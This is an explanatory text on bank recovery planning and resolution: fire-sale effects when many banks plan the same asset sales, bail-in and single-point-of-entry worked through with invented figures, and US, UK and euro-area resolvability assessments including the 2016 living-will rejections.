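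A 15% reduction can change a score. The hypothetical bank needs a capital ratio of 6% to meet its minimum, 9.5% to meet its minimum plus buffers, and 10.5% to clear its threshold. In this example, both capital scenarios would take the ratio to 5.9% if the bank took no recovery action, and the bank has the same capacity as Institution XYZ.

| | System-wide scenario | Combined scenario |
|---|---|---|
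| CET1 ratio on the bank's own figures | 10.4% (adequate) | 9.5% (just adequate) |
| CET1 ratio after a 15% reduction | 9.7% (adequate) | 9.0% (weak) |

When the range spans two levels like this, the supervisor chooses between them based mainly on how severe the scenarios were and how many of the bank's ratios sit at each level.

The EBF called such reductions subjective and argued that "no one is better placed than institutions themselves" to judge what is feasible. It also wanted supervisors to be able to raise the figure for a bank that had been too cautious. That seems fair, because the ECB's 15% is the gap between two sets of estimates and is weak evidence of how real recoveries turn out. But banks in difficulty usually tell only their supervisors, as the European Federation of Building Societies noted in its *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines on the overall recovery capacity*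 when it argued that banks could learn little from their peers' experience. If so, a supervisor with dozens of banks has probably seen more recoveries than any one of them.

The building societies' federation also objected to the scoring. A bank at 9.0% meets its minimum requirement and can keep operating, but it scores "weak" because it hasn't rebuilt its buffers. The federation argued that this goes beyond the directive, which only requires a plan to restore the bank's viability. The EBA kept the levels, which seem defensible because the bank at 9.0% has used all its recovery options and would have none for the next loss.

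### When every bank needs a buyer

A bank loses far more than 15% of its recovery capacity if the buyers disappear. In 2020 ECB Banking Supervision reviewed the plans that large banks had submitted in 2019, assuming that no bank could issue shares or sell a subsidiary. The banks' capital recovery capacity fell by 60% on average. With a 60% reduction, the hypothetical bank would recover to 7.7% in the system-wide scenario instead of 10.4%. It would still be above its minimum, but well short of its full buffers.

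The amount of liquidity banks could raise held up better, falling by 27% without wholesale funding (borrowing from other financial firms and large investors). However, raising it would take longer. Banks had expected to need three months to raise half of their liquidity capacity, but the ECB calculated that it would take six under pandemic conditions.

Some banks were especially exposed because they relied on so few options. For 37.5% of the banks, two options supplied 80% of the recovery capacity. These calculations assume a closed market and don't show that the market would close. But the banks wrote those plans before the pandemic, when few people were thinking about such a shock.

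A fire sale is a forced sale at a depressed price. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) that the price drops because the buyers who can make best use of an asset are usually in the same business as the seller, and are likely to be short of money at the same time. The asset then goes to an outsider, who pays less for it. In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Todd Pulvino found that airlines short of money got lower prices for used aircraft than their healthier rivals, and were more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, especially in downturns.

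Banks have an extra problem because many of them hold the same financial assets. Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar modelled this in *Vulnerable Banks* (2015). A bank that has made losses sells assets to reduce its debts, which lowers the price of those assets, so other banks holding them make losses and have to sell too. A bank that calculates its recovery capacity in isolation leaves out both the losses its sales would cause other banks and the losses their sales would cause it.

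Even a modest discount can defeat the purpose of selling assets. Suppose the invented bank from earlier, with $4.2 billion of capital and $60 billion of risk-weighted assets, sells $10 billion of business loans. It carries the loans at full value, and they have a risk weight of 100%.

| Price, per $100 of loans | Loss on the sale | CET1 ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | 8.4% |
| $97 | $0.3 billion | 7.8% |
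| $93 | $0.7 billion | 7.0% (no change) |
| $90 | $1.0 billion | 6.4% |

The break-even discount is the bank's CET1 ratio multiplied by the risk weight of the loans. For this bank it is 7% on loans with a 100% risk weight and 3.5% on mortgages with a 50% weight. A sale at a larger discount still raises cash but lowers the bank's capital ratio. A bank with a lower CET1 ratio reaches that point at a smaller discount.

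Now suppose ten such banks each plan to sell $10 billion of loans at full value, and buyers can absorb $40 billion at that price. Each plan is credible to a supervisor who reads it alone, because the sale would take up only a quarter of the market. But together the banks plan to sell $100 billion, more than twice what buyers can absorb at full value.

| | One bank sells | All ten sell |
|---|---|---|
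| Loans on offer | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Loans that each bank sells at full value | $10 billion | $4 billion, if they share the market equally |
| Each bank's CET1 ratio afterwards | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Gain | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |

The banks probably wouldn't share the market equally. The first four to sell could take all of it, and the other six would get nothing at that price. A bank that suspects this has a reason to sell before it needs to, or to accept a lower price than its rivals.

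A bank can cut its lending without finding a buyer, but this moves the problem to its borrowers. In October 2011 the EBA told a group of large European banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (2019), by Reint Gropp, Thomas Mosk, Steven Ongena and colleagues, found that the banks met the target by reducing their lending, not by raising more equity. Companies that depended more on those banks then grew and invested less. If only one bank cuts lending, some of its customers can move to competitors, but when many banks do it together the customers have nowhere else to borrow, and some will default on their existing loans.

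Cancelling dividends is the main exception, since it may work even better when every bank does it. If one bank cancels its dividend, investors may conclude that it is in trouble. When the ECB asked all its banks to stop paying dividends in March 2020, investors could learn nothing about any one bank from the decision. However, a bank with heavy losses may have no dividend to cancel.

The central bank can lend to all banks at once because it creates the money it lends. That makes it the most dependable source of liquidity in a general crisis, as long as banks have prepared the assets they would pledge as collateral. Its loans don't add capital, so a bank with large losses still needs investors or buyers.

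### Does any supervisor add the plans together?

The rules do address this problem. The international standard, quoted in the Toronto Centre's *Recovery Planning*, calls for options that cope with both stress at a single firm and stress across the market. The EU's detailed rules go further. Under *Article 19 Recovery options*, reproduced in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), supervisors must review whether a bank's range of options does enough to reduce the risk that other banks' recovery actions, taken at the same time, will create obstacles. They must also consider how far one bank's options conflict with another's. The EBA's 2014 draft of these rules, *Draft RTS on assessment of recovery plans*, already described this review as part of judging whether a plan is credible.

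But a supervisor applies these tests to one plan at a time. It can ask whether a bank relies too heavily on a crowded market without calculating how crowded the market would be. The ECB's 2020 exercise came closest, because it assumed that the same markets were closed to every bank at once. Its published results are averages of what each bank would lose, and don't include the total that banks planned to sell or an estimate of how much buyers could take. No supervisor appears to have published such a total for recovery plans, although one may have calculated it privately.

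The Bank of England has done something similar for financial markets. For its *system-wide exploratory scenario exercise final report* (2024), it asked about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, how they would respond to the same shock, and then combined their answers. Some firms were counting on lending that the banks did not intend to provide, which neither side could have discovered from its own plan.

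Recovery plans would be harder to add up, because each plan lists options and a bank rarely needs all of them. The EBF argues that a few decisive actions are often enough to cure even quite a severe crisis, so a simple total would overstate the sales. In the ten-bank case, though, if each bank sold only half of what it had planned, sales would still total $50 billion, more than the $40 billion the market could absorb.

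The German Banking Industry Committee (GBIC) complained that the guidelines concentrate on comparing banks with their peers, when they should help each bank find its best strategy. Peer comparison does have a weakness, because a supervisor may find plans more reassuring when they are alike. If ten banks each plan to sell $10 billion of similar loans, each plan looks normal beside the others.

The calculation would not be difficult for the euro area's largest banks, since they already report their recovery options to the ECB in a standard template. Estimating how much buyers could absorb in a crisis is harder, but a rough range would be enough. The supervisor could then tell each of the ten banks to count on selling $4 billion instead of $10 billion, without revealing what any other bank had planned.

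## How is a failed bank wound down without a bailout?

When a bank's recovery options run out, someone has to declare that it has failed. Doing so too early takes the business away from shareholders who might have saved it, while waiting too long uses up money needed for an orderly resolution. According to the Bank of England, the UK had no credible procedure for this in 2008, and its government put £137 billion of public money into the financial sector. The Bank set out its current approach to resolution in December 2023.

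### Who declares the failure

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, judges whether a bank is "failing or likely to fail". Broadly, this means the bank no longer meets the conditions of its licence or soon won't. The Bank of England, as resolution authority, then judges whether anything else, such as a new investor, is reasonably likely to prevent the failure. Before using its special powers, it must also find that they are necessary in the public interest and that ordinary insolvency would protect depositors and essential services less well. If the bank is failing but those last two tests aren't met, it goes into an insolvency procedure.

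In the US, the authority that licensed a bank, such as the OCC, decides when to close it and hand it to the FDIC. The bank's holding company would normally go through bankruptcy, but Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the government take over the company if a bankruptcy would seriously damage US financial stability.

The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes the three approvals needed for a government takeover. For a banking group, the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must each recommend the takeover by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must then approve it in consultation with the President. The company must be "in default or in danger of default", meaning that it is bankrupt or about to be, or is likely to lose nearly all its capital, owe more than it owns, or become unable to pay its debts. If its directors object,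 a federal court has 24 hours to decide whether the Secretary's finding was arbitrary.

Both countries' tests are forward-looking, so the authorities can act while a bank still has some capital and cash. The FDIC would prefer to take over late on a Friday afternoon, after US markets close, to have the weekend to prepare, but it accepts that a bank may not last until Friday.

### Sale, bridge bank, bad assets and payout

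The simplest solution is to sell the bank. Another bank takes over the deposits and some or all of the assets, and customers have a new bank on Monday morning. The authority can do this without the old shareholders' consent, but it needs a buyer that can value the business within days.

If no buyer is ready, the authority can move the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank it controls, while it keeps looking for one. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution* also covers moving assets into an asset management vehicle, a company that sells unwanted loans slowly to avoid a fire sale. If the vehicle pays $80 million for loans worth $60 million, whoever funds it has given the failed bank $20 million.

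The authorities may simply close a small bank. The deposit insurer repays depositors up to a legal limit, and a liquidator sells the assets. Suppose the bank has $90 million of deposits, of which $60 million are insured, and its assets sell for $80 million. In the US, insured and uninsured deposits rank equally, and the FDIC takes the place of the depositors it has repaid. The FDIC and the uninsured depositors each recover about 89 cents on the dollar, so the FDIC loses $6.7 million and the uninsured depositors lose $3.3 million. In the UK, insured deposits rank ahead of uninsured ones, so the insurer would recover all its money and the uninsured depositors would lose $10 million.

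This calculation also limits what the FDIC can pay a buyer. If a buyer will take on all the deposits and assets in return for $6 million from the FDIC, the sale costs the FDIC less than a payout and protects the uninsured depositors. If the buyer wants $8 million, the FDIC must choose a cheaper method, unless the government invokes an exception for risks to the whole financial system.

The UK government's *Banking Act 2009 special resolution regime code of practice* also lists temporary public ownership of the failed bank as an option, an outcome the other methods are meant to avoid.

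### Bail-in, with numbers

The largest banks are hard to sell because few rivals could afford them, and the combined bank would be even harder to resolve. Liquidating a bank that large would interrupt payments and lending for millions of customers. Bail-in instead keeps the bank open and makes its investors pay for the losses.

The bank below is invented, with figures in billions of dollars. It loses $90 billion.

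| | Before the loss | After the loss | After bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 910 | 910 |
| Deposits and other protected liabilities | 820 | 820 | 820 |
| Long-term debt | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Equity | 60 | –30 | 60 |

The first $60 billion of the loss wipes out the shareholders. The other $30 billion falls on the bondholders, whose claims shrink from $120 billion to $90 billion. Of the remaining claims, $60 billion becomes new shares and $30 billion remains debt. The bank's assets of $910 billion now match its liabilities and equity, and the depositors have lost nothing.

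The bondholders now own the bank. They have lost a quarter of their money if the new shares are worth their accounting value, and half of it if investors will pay only half that value. UK law compensates creditors who do worse in a resolution than they would have done in an insolvency, but a liquidator who had to sell $910 billion of assets in a hurry would probably recover less for them than the resolution did.

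Converting the $60 billion into equity matters as much as writing off the $30 billion, because a bank with no equity would satisfy neither its supervisor nor its depositors. The bank therefore needs enough debt both to cover its losses and to rebuild its capital.

| Loss ($bn) | New equity | Debt left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 30 | The bank reopens with its old level of equity |
| 120 | 60 | 0 | The bank reopens, but has no debt left to convert |
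| 150 | 30 | 0 | The bank has half its old equity and needs money from elsewhere |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | Depositors or their insurer face a loss of 20 |

The authorities won't know the exact loss over a weekend. If they estimate $90 billion in this example and the true figure is $110 billion, the reopened bank has equity of only $40 billion and may soon need a second rescue. They therefore have reason to convert more debt than first seems necessary, and to wait until accountants have valued the assets before settling how the shares are divided. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) explains the interim rights that creditors would hold until they receive their shares.

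### Single point of entry, step by step

A large banking group may have hundreds of companies in dozens of countries. If they all fail, courts and regulators in each country compete for the assets. Under the single point of entry strategy, only the holding company at the top fails, and the subsidiaries that deal with customers stay open.

To make this possible, the holding company borrows from investors and lends the money to its subsidiaries. In the invented group, the holding company has issued the $120 billion of bonds and lent the proceeds to its bank. It also owns the bank's $60 billion of equity. When the bank loses $90 billion, the holding company's shares in it become worthless and its loan to the bank is worth at most $90 billion, less than the $120 billion it owes its bondholders. Under the FDIC's plan, the resolution would go as follows.

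1. On Friday evening the FDIC becomes receiver of the holding company. The bank itself does not enter any procedure.
2. The FDIC creates a new company, the "bridge financial company", and moves the shares in the bank and the loan to the bank into it. The old shareholders and bondholders stay behind with claims on the old company. The FDIC needs no approval from a court or from creditors for this.
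3. The FDIC appoints a new board and chief executive and removes the managers responsible for the failure. Most other staff keep their jobs. The FDIC approves major decisions, and the new managers run the business.
4. The bridge company forgives $90 billion of its $120 billion loan to the bank. The bank's equity rises from minus $30 billion to plus $60 billion.
5. On Monday the bank opens as usual under its new owner.
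6. Creditors of the old holding company have 90 days to submit claims, and the FDIC generally has 180 days to rule on each one. Meanwhile the new managers correct whatever caused the failure and sell or close parts of the group.
7. After at least nine months, and once it has an independent valuation and audited accounts, the restructured company issues new shares and bonds, here $60 billion and $30 billion. The old bondholders receive them in exchange for their claims, and the company returns to private control.

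Authorities in some other countries plan to convert the debt within the existing company at about the time it fails, so that no bridge company is needed. The bondholders' losses would be the same.

If the bank lost $150 billion, forgiving the whole loan would leave it with only $30 billion of equity, and the FDIC might have to put it into a separate receivership. No authority has tried the strategy on a US bank of this size. When the FDIC published its plan, its chairman at the time, Martin Gruenberg, said that until the agency had used the strategy successfully "there will be questions as to whether it can be done", the ABA Banking Journal reported.

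### What has to be ready before the weekend

**Loss-absorbing capacity** is the equity and long-term debt that can absorb losses in resolution. It is called TLAC (total loss-absorbing capacity) for the largest international banks, and MREL (minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities) in the EU and UK. The Bank of England's guide says MREL is meant to ensure a bank has enough resources to absorb losses and then be restored to a level that keeps its licence and the market's confidence. The international minimum for the largest banks is 18% of risk-weighted assets. If the invented bank had $600 billion of risk-weighted assets, its $180 billion of equity and debt would come to 30%.

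The debt has to be long-term, because investors whose bonds mature in several years can't withdraw their money when they hear bad news. US rules also limit how much of this debt the largest banks can hold from one another, because one bank's bail-in could otherwise cause losses at others. Another rule requires the holding company to be "clean", with no short-term borrowing from outsiders and few other debts that would complicate a bail-in.

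A group must also decide where to put these resources. Foreign regulators are less likely to seize a local subsidiary's assets if the subsidiary already has a loan from its parent that can be written off. But money committed to one country is harder to use in another, and nobody knows where the losses will occur. The FDIC therefore wants groups to keep some resources uncommitted.

Bail-in, like the conversion of contingent convertible bonds, brings in no cash, so the invented bank still has $910 billion of assets afterward. Depositors may still be withdrawing money, and payment systems may demand more collateral, so the group needs enough cash in the right subsidiaries to meet its payments from Monday morning.

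A subsidiary can't stay open if its software supplier cancels its contract or its engineers leave. The largest US banks have added clauses to important service contracts that stop suppliers from terminating just because the group is in resolution. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve have also recommended that subsidiaries providing critical services hold enough resources to run for six months without help from the parent. The banks also have plans to retain key staff and keep access to payment systems.

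**A pause on derivatives.** Title II gives the FDIC one business day to arrange for a solvent company to take over a failed company's derivatives contracts. During that time, counterparties can't terminate the contracts because of the failure. Lehman's collapse suggests that many would stay if a solvent company took over. According to Suska, most of Lehman's counterparties first tried to move their trades to another dealer, and terminated them only when they couldn't. The pause did not apply in an ordinary bankruptcy, and foreign courts might not have enforced it, so in 2017 US regulators made the largest banks write similar limits on termination into their contracts.

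### How much capital and cash is enough?

The eight largest US banking groups all plan to use a single point of entry in bankruptcy, with Title II as the government's fallback. A holding company in bankruptcy can't count on the Treasury for cash, so its directors have to file while the group can still pay for its own resolution. US regulators therefore expect these groups to make four estimates, whose acronyms appear throughout their living wills.

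| | Capital | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| How much to hold before failure, and in which subsidiaries | RCAP (resolution capital adequacy and positioning) | RLAP (resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning) |
| How much the subsidiaries will need once the parent files | RCEN (resolution capital execution need) | RLEN (resolution liquidity execution need) |

Suppose the invented group expects its subsidiaries to pay out a net $80 billion at the worst point after the filing and to need another $40 billion for daily operations, so its RLEN is $120 billion. If it has $200 billion of cash and easily sold assets and is losing $20 billion a day, its directors have four days before they must file. They would have two and a half days if they expected outflows of $110 billion instead of $80 billion, and five and a half if they expected $50 billion. They have to rely on an estimate because no one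 can observe those outflows until the parent has filed.

Gould, who used to validate such models for banks, calls them "highly assumptions-driven" and says they lack the rigour of other financial models. He also objects that regulators introduced them through guidance, which is not supposed to be binding, yet banks have built them into the triggers that could determine when they file for bankruptcy. He would prefer to abolish the models. The FDIC is more positive. It calls the banks' estimates "a robust starting point" that it would check against supervisors' data and a range of projections. It expects the choice between bankruptcy and Title II to depend heavily on whether the group has enough liquidity to fund its own resolution.

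Gould is right that a single figure gives a false impression of precision. But if the estimates were abolished, the directors would still have to choose a filing date, with even less information. A range, with the assumptions that affect it most, would be more useful to them than a single figure or no estimate.

### Which strategy fits which bank

| Kind of bank | Likely strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
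| Small, with mostly insured deposits | Sale, or payout and liquidation | Customers can move to another bank without much disruption |
| Medium-sized or regional | Sale, often through a bridge bank | Most of the business is in one insured bank, which a buyer can take over whole or in parts |
| Very large, with closely connected subsidiaries | Bail-in with a single point of entry | Breaking up the group would interrupt services everywhere |
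| Very large, with national subsidiaries that fund themselves | Separate resolutions in several countries ("multiple point of entry") | Each part can survive or fail without the others |

The FDIC says that an ordinary receivership generally suits large US regional banks better than a single point of entry. The Bank of England's 2023 approach set the threshold for bail-in at £15 billion to £25 billion of assets, and it has since raised the range to £25 billion to £40 billion. These dividing lines are not strict, because a bank's importance depends on more than its size, and an authority can change its strategy when a bank fails. Regulators also examine whether a bank's preferred strategy would work, and can demand changes if it wouldn't.

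### Who pays, and who lends

Deposit insurance protects people who can't be expected to study their bank's accounts. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each US bank for each type of account ownership, €100,000 in the EU, and £120,000 in the UK, which raised its limit from £85,000 in December 2025. Banks pay for it through levies. In the US, no depositor has lost insured money since the FDIC was founded in 1933.

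Large resolutions need a bigger source of cash. Title II allows the FDIC to borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund for liquidity, but not to cover losses. For the first 30 days it can borrow up to 10% of the failed company's assets, or $100 billion for the invented group. Once the Treasury approves a repayment plan, the limit rises to 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, which could be as much as $819 billion. The loans carry a surcharge to encourage early repayment. If the failed group can't repay them, the FDIC must recover the money from other large financial companies.

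The law professor Arthur Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that imposing losses on the holding company's investors won't provide the resources needed, and that the plan still allows bailouts subsidised by taxpayers. Whether investors can provide enough capital depends on the size of the loss, and the invented bank's investors could cover $120 billion and still restore its equity. His objection is stronger on cash, because converting bonds into equity raises none and private lenders may stay away in a panic. The plan then relies on a government loan that could be very large. This still differs from the 2008 rescues, because shareholders lose everything and bondholders take losses before the Treasury does. But other financial companies provide the final guarantee, and they would probably be under stress at the same time.

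Banks in the euro area have paid about €80 billion in advance into the Single Resolution Fund, which can help to cover a failed bank's losses or rebuild its capital. Under the 2014 EU directive, shareholders and creditors must normally first bear losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's total liabilities and equity, and the fund's contribution is usually limited to 5%. For a bank the size of the invented one, investors would normally have to bear at least $80 billion, and the fund could usually contribute up to $50 billion. In the $150 billion case, investors would have lost far more than the minimum, and the fund could supply the missing $30 billion of equity.

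The Bank of England can lend against collateral to a bank in resolution, but smaller UK banks may also need new capital from elsewhere, because they don't have to issue debt for a bail-in. Under a law passed in 2025, the Bank of England can require the deposit insurance scheme to pay for a failing bank's new capital, so that it can sell the bank or run it as a bridge bank. The scheme recovers its costs through levies on other banks. The UK government's *Bank Resolution Recapitalisation Bill Code of Practice draft chapter* reserves this for banks whose own resources are insufficient and whose failure meets the public interest conditions. A failing bank that doesn't meet the public interest conditions would still go into insolvency. The Bank of England explained in April 2026 how it might require such a payment as part of a sale.

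## Can regulators change a bank's structure before it fails?

How easily an authority can wind down a bank depends on the bank's structure. Suppose a banking group needs to sell its mortgage business over a weekend. Its insured bank owns the loans, a service company that also supports the trading arm employs the staff, and a London subsidiary holds the software licence. A buyer would need agreements with all three companies, one of which might already be in insolvency proceedings abroad. If the group had put the loans, staff and licence into one company years earlier, the buyer could buy that company's shares instead.

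Nobody can do that kind of reorganising on the night a bank fails, so regulators in the US, the UK and the euro area judge large banks' resolvability in ordinary times and can order changes to a bank that falls short.

### How three systems judge a bank

In the US, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC assess whether a holding company's plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly resolution in bankruptcy. Their *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations* (2016) sorts a plan's faults into two grades. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies agree could undermine the plan's feasibility. A shortcoming is a less serious weakness that raises questions about feasibility, or one that only one agency considers a deficiency. Gould notes that "shortcoming" does not appear in the Dodd-Frank Act, although the agencies defined it in a rule they adopted in 2019.

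The Bank of England uses its Resolvability Assessment Framework to check that a bank has enough financial resources for a resolution, can keep doing business while it is resolved and restructured, and can coordinate and communicate with authorities and markets. The largest banks assess themselves and publish a summary, and then the Bank of England publishes its findings on each one.

The Bank of England's first assessment, in 2022, identified shortcomings at HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. Its second, *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024), found a shortcoming at one of the eight banks and "areas for further enhancement", the mildest grade, at five. The Bank found nothing more serious than a shortcoming and concluded that a major UK bank could enter resolution safely. In reaching that conclusion, it assumed that foreign authorities would cooperate as intended. This matters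 a great deal for a group like HSBC, because authorities in several countries would resolve its subsidiaries separately.

In the UK, banks had to report by 2 October 2026, and the Bank of England will publish its findings in June 2027, according to *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (Smith, 2026), a letter from the head of the Bank's resolution directorate.

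In the euro area, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, writes the resolution plans for the largest banks and judges the banks' resolvability as it does so. Its 2020 *Expectations for Banks* covered seven areas, including liquidity and the separation of business lines, and gave banks until the end of 2023 to comply. The Board publishes results for the sector without naming individual banks, so investors learn less about a bank than they would in the UK or the US.

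| | US holding companies | UK | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder findings | Shortcoming: the company fixes it by its next full plan | Area for further enhancement, or shortcoming: the bank fixes it and the Bank of England checks | The Board writes to the bank with the work it expects |
| Serious findings | Joint deficiency: the company submits a revised plan by a deadline | Deficiency, or substantive impediment to resolution | Substantive impediment: the bank has four months to propose a remedy |
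| If the bank doesn't fix the problem | Stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or limits on growth, activities or operations | A legal direction to remove the obstacle, under the Banking Act 2009 | An order to limit exposures, stop an activity or change the group's legal structure |
| Forced sale of assets | Possible after two more years | Possible as part of a direction | Possible as part of an order |

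European authorities have stronger powers on paper than US agencies, because they can order a specific change to a bank's structure once they have rejected the bank's own remedy. In the US, two agencies have to agree at every step, and the strongest measure takes years to reach. But the euro area's authorities have been slow to use their powers. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2021 that the Single Resolution Board's plans described possible obstacles without settling whether they were substantive. A finding that they are substantive starts the four-month deadline for the bank to propose a remedy.

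### The 2016 rejections

Large US groups filed their first living wills in 2012. In 2014, after the second round, the FDIC's board decided that the plans of the eleven largest filers were not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join the finding, so the finding had no legal force. But the two agencies sent joint letters in which they criticised the plans for unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. The agencies also said the banks had failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes they needed, and warned that they expected significant progress in the 2015 plans.

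On 13 April 2016 the agencies announced their decisions on those plans. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016), this was the first time they had jointly found any plan not credible.

| Bank | Verdict | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not credible (both agencies) | Liquidity estimates, legal structure, winding down derivatives, triggers for filing |
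| State Street | Not credible (both) | Capital, liquidity estimates, shared services, legal structure |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Not credible (both) | Shared services, assumptions about a bridge bank, legal structure |
| Wells Fargo | Not credible (both) | Errors in the plan, shared services, legal structure |
| Bank of America | Not credible (both) | Liquidity estimates, triggers for filing |
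| Goldman Sachs | Not credible (FDIC only) | Derivatives, liquidity estimates |
| Morgan Stanley | Not credible (Federal Reserve only) | Liquidity |
| Citigroup | Shortcomings only | Triggers for filing |

The agencies faulted the legal structure of four of the five banks whose plans they rejected. They used the term "legal entity rationalization", which means setting criteria for which companies a group should have and what each should do, then applying those criteria whenever the group creates a company or enters a business. They told JPMorgan to write clearer criteria and to list businesses it could sell, with the likely buyers and the obstacles to each sale.

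Other faults were in the strategy itself. JPMorgan planned to shrink its trading business after the parent filed for bankruptcy. This depended partly on its trading subsidiaries keeping, or quickly regaining, investment-grade credit ratings, and the bank had no adequate fallback if they didn't. The agencies asked it to estimate what an orderly wind-down of its derivatives would cost in that case. Wells Fargo planned to split itself into regional parts and sell them, but had not described each region in enough detail for anyone to do so. Its plan also contained errors that undermined the agencies' confidence in its preparations.

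Seven of the eight plans therefore failed in the view of at least one agency. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided the legal consequences only because the agencies disagreed about their plans, and both still had to fix the faults by July 2017. The five banks whose plans both agencies rejected had until 1 October 2016 to fix theirs.

Four of the five banks passed, but Wells Fargo failed. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (13 December 2016) reports that the bank had dealt with the errors in its plan but not with its legal structure or shared services. According to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*, the agencies complained in their letter that much of the bank's approach to its structure consisted of a few sentences of aspirations.

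The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international bank entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary. They gave the bank until 31 March 2017 to submit a revised plan, and said that if that plan fell short they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their 30 September 2016 level. The March plan passed. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017), the restrictions ended on 24 April, a little over four months after they began.

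Such a short ban on acquisitions probably did the bank little harm. The threatened freeze on its existing businesses, and the embarrassment of being the only bank whose plan failed, may have mattered more. A longer restriction can do much more harm. In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets because of weak controls, after employees had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. That cap, which was unrelated to the bank's living will, lasted until 2025.

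The case also shows how long the full US procedure takes. Wells Fargo filed its plan in July 2015, and the agencies could not have forced it to sell anything before December 2018. The procedure can change a healthy bank's structure, but it is far too slow for a bank losing capital as fast as those in the earlier examples.

### From Citigroup's shortcomings to a clean result

The agencies have not jointly found a deficiency in any plan from the eight largest groups since 2016. They found shortcomings in four of the 2017 plans and six of the 2019 plans. The 2019 shortcomings, including Citigroup's, concerned whether a bank could produce reliable data under stress.

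Citigroup had the best result in 2016, but its data problems lasted longer than its rivals'. In November 2022 it was the only one of the eight with a shortcoming. In June 2024 the agencies criticised how Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan planned to wind down their derivatives. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it only a shortcoming, so the milder grade applied.

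When the Federal Reserve and the FDIC cleared all the plans in May 2026, they also judged that these four banks had fixed their derivatives problems. That finding is reasonable evidence of improvement because it concerns specific, known weaknesses. The absence of new faults is harder to interpret, because the reviewers also wanted a lighter process. *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*, issued the same day, said the FDIC aimed to drop or change requirements whose benefits did not justify the burden.

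### What banks changed

The agencies reported that, by April 2016, all eight groups had signed an industry agreement on pausing derivatives terminations. Many had issued substantial long-term debt from their holding companies, and many had changed their contracts with key suppliers. Some had prepared businesses for sale. Banks had made fewer changes to their legal structures, and many had only developed proposals.

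Dearie (2016), then acting head of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, agreed that its members had changed their structures in response to the regulators' feedback. He was defending them against the rejections that day, so he had reason to stress their progress.

Later evidence on structure is mixed. Linda Goldberg and April Meehl of the New York Fed found in *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (2020) that large US groups had reduced their number of legal entities since the crisis, but that the range of industries those entities worked in had shifted more than it had shrunk. Entity counts can also mislead, because closing 500 empty companies changes little, while moving one payments team into a company that would survive the parent's bankruptcy could decide whether a resolution works.

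The clearest change was that holding company debt became compulsory. A Federal Reserve rule adopted in December 2016 requires each of the eight groups to have long-term debt of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, plus a surcharge that varies with its importance to the financial system. The subject had come up earlier in the living will process, but the requirement came through an ordinary rule, after a public consultation.

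### Did investors notice?

If investors believed a large bank could fail without being rescued, they would charge it more for funding. Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina tested this in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018). They compared banks that had to write living wills with a weighted mix of banks outside the rule, chosen to have similar funding costs before the rule. They measured how far the costs moved apart afterward.

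Cetorelli and Traina found that the living-will rule raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of its total funding cost. For a bank with $1 trillion of funding, that is $2.2 billion a year. The effect was larger for banks more important to the financial system. Across all affected banks, it came to about $42 billion a year. They interpreted this as a cut in the subsidy banks receive when investors expect a bailout.

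Most of the increase came from the cost of equity. The cost of deposits barely moved, as one would expect, because insured depositors have little reason to care whether their bank would be rescued. This makes a general change in the banks' funding a less likely explanation for the result.

The main weakness is that living wills were one of several reforms aimed at the same banks in the same years. New capital surcharges and stress tests could also have changed what investors demanded, and a comparison with smaller banks can't fully separate the causes. The $42 billion is therefore better read as an estimate of the combined effect of living wills and other changes from the same period.

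Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu reached a similar conclusion by another method in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025). They compared the cost of the largest US banks' debt with the banks' risk of insolvency, and found that creditors thought a government rescue much less likely after Lehman's failure. They did not try to isolate the effect of living wills either. The two studies give good reason to think that investors took the post-crisis reforms seriously. They show that investors expect to lose more if a bank fails, but not that a resolution would work.

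### Guidance that banks had to follow

Gould objects to guidance that becomes binding, and his objection applies to the structural changes as well as the capital and liquidity estimates. The agencies issued guidance for the 2017 plans in April 2016, on the same day as the rejections. They didn't ask for public comments on largely the same text until 2018, and they adopted it in 2019. Gould says banks treated the guidance as binding because regulators could eventually break up a bank whose plan failed.

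The agencies' announcement supports him. In December 2016 they wrote that they might find a bank's 2017 plan not credible if it did not satisfactorily address the guidance, which makes the guidance a rule in practice.

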